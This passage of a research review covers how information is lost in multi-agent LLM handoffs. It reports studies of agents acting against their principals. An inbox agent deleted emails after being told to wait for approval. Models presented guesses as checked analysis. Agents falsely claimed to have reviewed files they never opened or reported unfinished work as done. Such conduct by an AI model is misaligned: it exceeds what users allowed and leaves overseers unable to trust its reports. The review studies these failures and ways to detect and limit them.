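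### An inbox agent that stopped waiting for permission

Wang and colleagues modelled one experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails, reportedly after its history was compacted. In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b was told to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until instructed. The researchers compacted its history at 100,000 tokens and then told it to continue, but never approved a deletion.

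No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Agents therefore violated the instruction in 37% of sessions where the summary omitted it and 8% of sessions where the summary kept it, which is close to Chen's result for lost rules. The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, each continued five times, so they provide weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would.

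When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the agent asked for confirmation while calling the delete function, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking for better summaries helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues told the summary writer to preserve every constraint that should govern later replies, the share of constraints kept in the long chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. Repeating a rule, stressing its importance or stating it later in the session also helped, but none of these reliably preserved the rule.

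Keeping the rules in a separate list worked much better. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to the list, which the software places after the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the planted constraints. Agents choosing between a permitted and a forbidden option picked the permitted one 93–96% of the time with the list, compared with 54% after ordinary compaction and 59–71% with the complete history. Agents can follow a rule more easily when it appears directly before the next request than when it appears 100,000 tokens earlier.

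Chen's version, "constraint pinning", reinserts the rules word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Chen also tested permitted requests. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in their full history, so pinning did not make the agents overcautious.

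Other designs apply the same idea to teams. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes sorting stored items by type and copying constraints exactly, including when a planner summarises its material before delegating. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, places each agent's mandate ahead of its summary and lets the agent look up earlier details.

A list can protect only the rules it includes. Wang and colleagues' small model reads only user messages, so in the migration example it would miss finance's condition, which is in a guide that the first agent opened. A list can also include rules that nobody set. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines this problem in agents' summaries, which can add policy without support. Wang and colleagues' procedure offers some protection against this, because each entry includes a short quotation from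 the user's message.

An agent may ignore even a complete and accurate list, as the inbox agent sometimes did. For actions that are hard to undo, Li and colleagues propose a design in which software stores each rule with its scope and expiry date and checks the action against it before the agent can proceed. Using it would require someone to translate every rule into a condition that a program can test. Finance's approval would be an easy case, because the program could block the switch-over until the approval was on file, whatever the note contained.

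## Well-formed messages that overstate certainty or work done

In the migration example, lost doubt and the misreport are overstatements, whereas a weakened note understates a requirement. One note presented a guess about euros as a fact, and the other reported 14 finished tables when there were 12. The receiver could not have detected either error from the note's form.

### How a near-tie becomes a firm choice

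An agent often has to settle on one option before work can continue. For example, a search tool needs one query, and a currency field needs one currency. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the information lost in this step with an agent choosing among three search queries. The table gives the probability the agent assigns to each query in two situations.

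| | Confident agent | Undecided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Query B | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Query C | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| **Message sent** | **Query A** | **Query A** |

Entropy measures how uncertain each agent is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The confident agent has an entropy of 0.33 bits, and the undecided agent has 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. If the probabilities are accurate, query A is the wrong choice 5% of the time for the confident agent and 64% of the time for the undecided one, but the search tool receives the same text from both.

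A receiver can try to judge the query for itself, but any rule that uses only the message will give the same answer in both situations. If the two are equally common, the best single estimate of the chance that A is right is (0.95 + 0.36)/2, or about 66%, which is much too low for one situation and much too high for the other. Poor search results may later lead the receiver to doubt A, but they won't show that B was almost as promising.

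Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a well-formed query, function call or data field, and the receiver trusts it more than the sender had reason to. In one of their illustrations, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no indication that the question was ambiguous.

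### Confidence scores, words and internal states

Shi and colleagues tested how much of the sender's uncertainty a receiver can recover. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires several facts that the model had to find with a web search. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. They counted the model as certain if most answers fell into one group and uncertain if they were spread over many.

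A predictor, standing in for the receiver, then had to tell uncertain cases from certain ones. In one condition it received the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while producing its answer. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
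|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and information from the hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a related analysis of 600 questions, the model was uncertain about 79% of the time. If the mix was similar here, always predicting "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the predictor with a description in words. In the same analysis, the rate of uncertainty differed little between easy, medium and hard questions (78%, 82% and 77%), so a receiver can't use a question's official difficulty as a substitute for the sender's own doubt.

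Shi and colleagues conclude that agents should pass on some of their internal state, because a single score reduces different kinds of uncertainty to one number. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they defined "uncertain" by a threshold on the entropy of the 20 answers, which is itself a single number. A sender that attached this entropy to its answer would have let the receiver identify every uncertain case. A sender could also run the predictor on its own hidden states and pass on only the result, which would serve the receiver just as well as the states themselves. The test therefore shows that this particular score was poor, but not that scores in general are inadequate.

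The paper's better argument for sharing hidden states is that a receiver cannot tell from a confidence score what to do next. In the soundtrack example, a confidence of 60% might lead the receiver to repeat the same search, while a sentence saying that the film had two composers would lead it to ask which one the user meant. But that sentence can be sent without sharing hidden states. Hidden states could add something when a model's uncertainty is hard to put into words, but the experiment did not test whether a receiver would then choose a better action.

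Shi and colleagues acknowledge that passing on internal states also has practical drawbacks. The developer needs access to the sending model's internal states, which many commercial services do not provide, and the receiving model has to be compatible with the sending model. People also cannot read these messages. The researchers still consider scores and plain text useful for simple risks.

They also compared how several language models treated an earlier agent's output with and without an uncertainty signal, and every model was less overconfident with the signal. This supports sending some indication of doubt, but the paper describes its methods only for the Qwen experiment. The comparison also measured only overconfidence, so a receiving model that had become warier of every output, including the sound ones, would also have appeared to improve.

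### Doubt that disappears before the message

A score or sentence expressing uncertainty helps only if the sender reports its doubt honestly, which models do not always do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. The clearest concerning pattern was confident final answers that the model's private reasoning could not support, mostly in mathematics.

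In one example, the model was given a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it wrote that B was the typical answer to such puzzles and that, without a clearer picture, it would choose B. In its reply, it wrote that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked them. A second agent reading that reply would have received an analysis the model had not done.

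Numbers can also change between a model's reasoning and its message. Asked how likely some code was to compile, the model settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the number in a message is not necessarily the one the model arrived at. This is a reason to measure uncertainty, by sampling several answers or examining hidden states, rather than ask a model to state it. In the cube puzzle, though, the reasoning already contained the doubt in plain words, and the sender could have copied it.

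These examples come from training. In monitored use inside Anthropic, fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses misrepresented how it reached an answer as badly as one in which it guessed at an answer key and presented the guess as a computed result. The card's other evidence is mixed. People who tried the model before its release complained that it made overconfident claims and later retracted them. But it scored close to the maximum on a test of whether it reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command.

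Expressions of doubt can also disappear when a second writer retells a finding. They were among the first details lost in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of retold news articles. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in a real software case, in which a program was playing no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The main agent's final report stated as fact that the component produced a stream without audio data and that this caused the silence. Nothing the agent had observed singled out that component, and later tests did not settle the matter.

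### Reviews of files that nobody opened

False reports of work are easier to measure than doubt that was left out of a message, because a researcher can compare an agent's claims with the log of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test called OverclaimBench to do this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its log shows it did not do. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or on the quality of the rest of its work.

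The test has five tasks, each of which asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief.

| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release payment software | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan for a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

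Every collection fits into every tested model's context window, so a model cannot have skipped files for lack of room. The prompts contained no pressure to cheat and included an instruction to report how the agent had scoped the review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

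The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent or a subagent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's reply, any saved report and a list of the opened and unopened files. It classified whether the agent had disclosed the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed to have read everything.

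| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
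| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| **All** | **774** | **152** | **213** | **409** | **80%** |

Smyth and colleagues count both silence and false claims as misleading, which gives the headline figure of 80.4%. About 53% of the incomplete reviews contained a false claim and 28% were silent. When the sender is silent, a careful receiver can still ask which files it opened, but a false claim has already given the receiver a wrong answer to that question.

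The combined figure also hides large differences between models. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 were misleading about equally often, but Grok mostly said nothing about the gap, while Fable almost always claimed a complete review. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it, and it had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models. Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 5 likewise found large improvements in how it discloses important facts and poor work.

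These counts understate the real gaps, because an agent that opened every file, read one line of each and claimed to have studied everything would not count as overclaiming. Agents read every distinctive line in the collection in only 19.3% of all runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they opened every file, they read less than half of those lines.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary work. There are only five tasks, and the researchers designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how Claude models compare with the others.

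### What the false reports concealed

The planted defects show what the reader of a false report loses. For example, one defect was a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file opened | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Gap admitted | 367 of 478 (77%) |

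Runs with a false claim missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not, so the false claim itself does not cause the misses. Runs that honestly reported an incomplete review missed the most, partly because many of them came from the proof task, where defects were hardest to detect. But their readers could have ordered another review, while readers of a false claim had no reason to do so.

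Some agents approved a file after reading a defect in it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In several runs, the model restated the step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. In the same reports, it claimed that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory. If so, it described the proof it expected and need not have intended to deceive anyone.

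Training could also explain these misleading reports without any intent to deceive. If the people or programs grading a model check only its report, a confident claim of completion can earn a better grade than an admission that the work is unfinished, and the model learns to make such claims. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them, in which case it could learn to report completion whether or not it had done the work. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed its graders for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

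### Reviews with and without subagents

OverclaimBench also includes a controlled experiment on delegation. Six Claude and GPT models repeated each of the five tasks 20 times per condition. In one condition, the prompt required them to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other it forbade this. All 1,200 runs followed the instruction. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the study's percentages.

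| Result, 600 runs per condition | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of distinctive lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| … with a false claim of completeness | 207 | 98 |
| … with the gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| … with the gap admitted | 66 | 12 |

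Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8% with subagents. The increase came mostly from the Claude models, because the GPT models were already close to 100%.

The share of all runs that produced a misleading report matters more to someone who doesn't know whether the report they receive is complete. Delegation lowered that share from 46% (276 of 600 runs) to 31% (183), but only because more reviews were complete. When a review did have a gap, delegation made the agent much less likely to admit it.

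The two groups of incomplete reviews are not quite comparable either. Of the 195 incomplete reviews with subagents, 64 came from GPT-5.6-terra and only six from Opus 5. The gaps in these reviews may also have been smaller and easier to overlook.

In the main experiment, where the models could choose whether to delegate, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 56% of their incomplete runs with subagents and 74% of those without. The controlled experiment showed a different pattern and is better evidence, because in the main experiment the models chose to delegate more often on some tasks than on others.

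### False and unsupported claims in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied reports from ordinary work in SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between software developers and coding agents. The developers had agreed to the logging, and the code was public. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it says more than those records support. This definition covers both misreports and the omission of uncertainty.

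To learn what such claims look like, the researchers began with cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the problem. They found 395 such claims and could establish what had gone wrong in 339. The categories of error overlap slightly.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place. |
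| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory listing showed ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible cause of the missing sound as the established one. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |

These four categories contain eleven narrower types. The most common, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, where the agent did part of a job and reported the whole job as done. In another 71 claims, the agent promised that the software would handle a condition that it did not handle. In a further 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one of these, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured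 the developer that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

Most of these agents had done real work, and many of the tests they mentioned had passed. A receiver that sees a real test result next to a claim may therefore accept the claim even when the result does not support it. The shares may differ among false claims that nobody noticed, since this sample includes only cases where a developer objected and the agent conceded.

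To estimate the rate, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true rate could be higher because the logs were insufficient to resolve some claims, and sessions whose work was abandoned may be missing from the collection.

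The figure happens to be close to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs that falsely claimed a complete review, but the similarity isn't evidence for either result. The figure covers any unfaithful claim in everyday work, while the OverclaimBench rate covers one specific claim in tasks designed to tempt agents into skipping files.

### How well a detector found them

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the log of the work up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the log, and gives a verdict on each with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the categories above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

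The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that the researchers had also marked as unfaithful, and recall is the share of all unfaithful claims that the method flagged. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims | Average of the two F1 scores |
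|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| Simple request | 78.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% | 92.9% | 80.4% |

Given the simple request, a strong model missed two in five unfaithful claims, even though it had the whole log. The detector missed about one in eight. Only the detector caught the false claim in one report, where an agent said it had built a list with infinite scrolling but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

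The detector also raised some doubtful alarms. It flagged a report that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. But the file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. An agent that had to satisfy such a detector would spend some of its time checking things that were already obvious.

The comparison does not show which part of the detector helped, because the detector differed from the simple request in its categories, its claim-by-claim procedure and its prescribed answers. The researchers also warn that their own labels may share the detector's errors. Most importantly, the detector needs the sender's log, which the receiver of a handoff note usually lacks.

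### When the reader is another agent

Most of this evidence concerns reports written for people. OverclaimBench scores the main agent's answer to a user, and the SWE-chat reports went to developers. Yang and colleagues list reports from subagents to an orchestrator as a topic for future research. The same kinds of model write both kinds of report, so there is good reason to expect similar faults, but neither study measured how often these faults occur in reports between agents.

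The delegation experiment comes closest to showing this kind of overstatement between agents. When subagents did much of the reading, admissions of a gap fell from 66 to 12. A subagent may have told the main agent that it had read all its files when it had not, or it may have reported the gap accurately and the main agent left it out of its answer to the user. The study did not score the subagents' messages, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations.

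More is known about what receivers do with the claims they get, though little of it is quantified. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 states that the model can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues fairly cite this as an acknowledgement by Anthropic, but it came from a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which the company had asked to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and mentioned internal reports and "preliminary measurements" of unverified relaying. Anthropic published the review and called it broadly reasonable. It did not give a rate for unverified relaying, but said that it planned to analyse settings with several agents in future.

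Reports about other Claude models are more favourable but offer just as little evidence. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, some internal users praised that model for resisting wrong conclusions from its subagents. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completed tasks than previous models, but this finding does not specifically address whether the model checks its subagents' claims.

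The strongest evidence on receivers is still the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, who found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source. A receiver can also make matters worse by overstating a claim, as in the sound-playback case in SWE-chat, where the main agent turned a tentative suggestion into a firm conclusion.

People also miss some agent failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about ways in which agents mishandle delegated work, including misrepresenting their own actions. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than did users who only found it plausible. A new agent at a handoff has no such experience unless someone writes it into the agent's instructions.

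A person also tends to use the result. The developer with the faulty plugin tried to start it and saw it hang, and in other SWE-chat cases developers restarted a server or looked at the pull request. Developers then sent a little over four more messages on average to settle a false claim. A receiving agent with the right tools could make the same check, but its task may never require it. For example, an agent that writes release notes from the plugin report doesn't need to start the plugin.

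## What is lost when several agents' results are combined

When a handoff has one sender, as most of those described so far did, the receiver can carry everything forward. An orchestrator that has to write a single result from five subagents' reports must choose between statements that disagree and decide how much weight to give a fact that only one report contains. A fact can therefore reach the orchestrator intact and still be missing from the result.

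### A security rule missing from a valid file

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, begins with an example about container images, which are files that package a program with everything it needs to run. A configuration manager agent passes on the name of a verified image, and a security auditor agent, working from different information, names another image. A deployment engineer agent combines the two messages into a file that tells the servers what to run. The file is complete and valid and passes every check on the outcome, but it leaves out the verified image.

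Even a careful engineer could have done this, because both messages name an image with equal authority and nothing in the example shows which one takes precedence. In a chain with only the manager's message to pass on, the engineer would not have had to choose.

A recorded run with GPT-4.1 mini shows that a fact can disappear even when no other fact obviously competes with it. One agent reported a "Critical Security Constraint" that all images come from an approved private store. The agent that merged this report with one other wrote a full deployment file, including the number of copies to run and their resource limits, but left out the rule. In another run, one of three reports required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The merged plan covered the rest of the data system but mentioned neither requirement.

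### Following a planted identifier

The benchmark contains 900 tasks from software engineering, operations and data engineering, each for two to six agents. There are 180 tasks for each of five communication patterns. The first four are a chain, a tree that branches out from one agent, a converging pattern in which several agents report to one, and a fully connected pattern in which every agent can write to every other. The fifth group consists of custom patterns that fit none of these descriptions, for example because they contain loops.

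In 232 of the tasks, the researchers measured whether information survives. They placed a unique identifier, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, in the instructions of an agent at the start of the pattern and searched the other agents' outputs for exactly that text. Each agent belongs to a layer, numbered from 0 at the start. The score is

tracer durability = deepest layer whose output contains the identifier / deepest layer in the pattern

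In a chain of four agents, the layers are numbered 0 to 3. If the third agent writes the identifier but the fourth does not, durability is 2/3. The last two columns of the table show how often an agent dropped an identifier that the agent before it had written.

| Model | Durability, all patterns | Durability, chain | Durability, converging | Dropped per handoff, chain | Dropped per handoff, converging |
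|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 97.4% | 81.7% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.3% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 40% | 65% |

The communication pattern explained between 7% (for Qwen) and 40% (for Llama) of the variance in durability. These figures are weak evidence about merging in particular, because they include the fully connected pattern, where all four models scored 100%. In that pattern, an agent can get the identifier directly from its source and doesn't need another agent to relay it.

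Comparing the chain with the converging pattern is more informative. Durability was 16 to 28 percentage points lower in the converging pattern, depending on the model. However, the researchers designed different tasks for each pattern, so the tasks could still explain some of the difference. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Mazumder and colleagues examined all 90 converging runs in which the identifier did not reach the end. In 47 of them, the merging agent received the identifier but left it out. In 21, the merging agent kept it but a later agent dropped it. In the other 22, it never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the first agent had not written it in any message. Merging therefore accounts for about half of these losses.

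Exact matching also counts a correct paraphrase as a loss, such as "keep raw data for 97 days" in place of the identifier. The researchers ruled out paraphrase because none of the 47 merged outputs contained words from the identifier, but a plain statement of the rule might share no words with a string such as DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS. At least some of the losses are real, because the rule itself was missing in the two recorded runs above.

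The four models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Qwen, the best of them, dropped the identifier five times as often in the converging pattern as in the chain, compared with 1.6 times for Llama. Qwen's ratio is high mainly because it almost never failed in a chain. Its gap of 13 percentage points was the smallest of the four, so better models may lose less when they merge reports, but studies of stronger models have used other tests.

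### Tests in which each agent holds part of the evidence

In 1985, social psychologists devised the "hidden profile", a test for groups of people in which all members share facts that favour a wrong option, and each also holds private facts that together favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of these experiments, which found that groups talked much more about the shared facts than the private ones and chose the right option less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

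Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for agents, a collection they call HiddenBench. In one task, four agents have to decide where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both places can take people in, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also holds one private fact:

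- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway. No private fact looks decisive by itself, so an agent that shares only what seems important may withhold one.

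Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents did not know that the other agents had different facts, and larger teams did worse. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts, compared with 23.3% and 73.3% for GPT-4.1 agents.

These percentages do not estimate how often teams fail in ordinary work. A program generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents nearly always got wrong when each had only its own share of the facts. The tasks are also designed so that the shared facts point to a wrong answer, which may not be true of a real project.

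In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software instead. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that were all necessary to solve it and together were sufficient. On average across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the source documents themselves.

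On 53 legal problems, the success rate of the strongest of these models, GPT-5.5, rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on a message went from 32 to 128 tokens. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Some of the loss in divided work therefore comes from messages that are too short.

### Readers that have the fact and still decide wrongly

Ignored input was the rarest communication failure in MAST, but annotators can hardly tell when an agent gives a message too little weight. Researchers can test for this by keeping the useful messages the same and changing what else the final agent reads.

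Park and colleagues tested 44 tax problems with three models, including GPT-5.5. Some agents held facts necessary to solve the problem. Others had only other source material but still wrote messages about the problem. A final decision maker that received all the messages succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from agents without a necessary fact, changed nothing else, and reran the decision, success rose to 68.9%.

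Deleting the messages of agents that lacked necessary facts made almost no difference when those agents also had no source material. The harm therefore came from what they wrote after reading material that did not settle the question. The experiment does not show whether their messages contradicted the useful facts or just made them harder to find. Deleting such messages is also not a practical remedy, because an orchestrator seldom knows in advance which reports contain nothing it needs.

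The number of agents behind a fact can also mislead a reader. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave four models lists of facts in which each line named the agents that held the fact. In the classic hidden profile, where each useful fact has one holder and each misleading fact has four, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. Shuffling the names had a similar effect. The models had treated a fact with four holders as stronger evidence, even though the researchers had given those agents the fact and none had observed it independently.

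Favouring facts that few agents mention works extremely well on HiddenBench, where the useful facts are always placed with single agents, but it did not help on tasks without that pattern. When a small Qwen model had room for only some of the HiddenBench facts, it was right 88.2% of the time if the list put the rarest first and 42.1% if the selection was random. Imel and colleagues wrote new tasks in which useful and misleading facts could each be either shared or private. On those tasks, accuracy was 64.0% when the rarest facts were chosen and 64.5% when the choice was random. A merging agent has good reason to look at a fact that only one report contains, but the fact's rarity is not evidence that it matters.

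Debates between agents show the same pull towards the majority. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is built on 3,211 failed debates, but it also examines successful ones to see how often the correct answer wins when only a minority holds it at the start. That answer won in 5.8% of all debates and lost in 13.5%, so it won in about three in ten of the debates that began this way. On ethical questions, it won in 1.9% of debates and lost in 28.8%. On one set of questions that required several facts, it won in 9.9% and lost in 12.3%, but on another set it won in 6.4% and lost in 15.2%.

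Correct minority answers lost more often in teams of seven than in teams of three. Agents ignored corrections about as often whatever the team's size, roles or hierarchy. After an agent ignored a correction, the team went on to agree too early in 60.4% of cases, 1.2 times the rate in comparable debates. This association is modest and does not show that ignoring the correction caused the early agreement.

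A rule that always favoured the dissenter would cause other errors. In 35% of all debates, the team began with a correct majority and kept the right answer, while in another 3.6% it began with a correct majority but abandoned the right answer. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so these proportions could differ for stronger models.

### How much agents need to tell one another

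Whether merging loses information also depends on what the senders report. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who orders one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. If each reports the probability that the delivery was correct, both must answer 50%, whichever type they saw. An orchestrator learns nothing from combining these reports, although both are honest and accurate. It could have settled the question if the agents had reported the connector types instead.

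The data processing inequality allows for this, since a probability is a very short summary of what an agent knows. Together the agents have one full bit of information about whether the connectors match, but their estimates contain none of it. In a larger test with 60 pairs of orders and products, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the product details gave all 60. Estimates can be enough when each agent has an independent reading of the same thing, such as the state of a machine, but they fail when the answer depends on how the agents' facts fit together. An orchestrator that asks its subagents only for verdicts may therefore not receive the information it needs.

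Asking a question first can shorten the message. Suppose one agent holds a manual with K yes-or-no entries and a second agent knows which entry matters. If the first agent must write without knowing the question, it needs about K bits. If the second agent asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the answer takes one. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 test cases correctly when one agent asked first, and 74 when it did not.

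The advantage disappeared when a compact code let the whole manual fit into one message. But the receiver must also be able to use that message. With 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received the complete table but still got three of 25 cases wrong. It got all of them right after Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves how much agents must communicate on three kinds of task when they divide a long text equally.

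| Task | Example | Communication needed | Do more agents save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the value stored under a given name | The same for any number of agents | No |
| State tracking | Is the number of ones in a string odd or even? | Grows with the number of agents | Yes |
| Reasoning in several steps | Who is the friend of B's boss? | Grows with the number of steps | No |

As an example of state tracking, suppose four agents divide the string 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00, and each reports whether its piece has an even or odd number of 1s. They report "even", "odd", "odd" and "even". Two odd counts add up to an even one, so the total is even. The orchestrator has all the information it needs, although the reports omit almost everything else about the string.

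For the question about B's boss, one agent knows that the boss is A and another knows that A's friend is C. The second agent has no reason to mention its fact until it learns the first, so one round of simultaneous reports is not enough, and the orchestrator has to ask again after each answer. These proofs concern idealised models that follow the best procedure without mistakes, so they show the minimum communication needed, and a real team may need more.

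### Results that do not fit together

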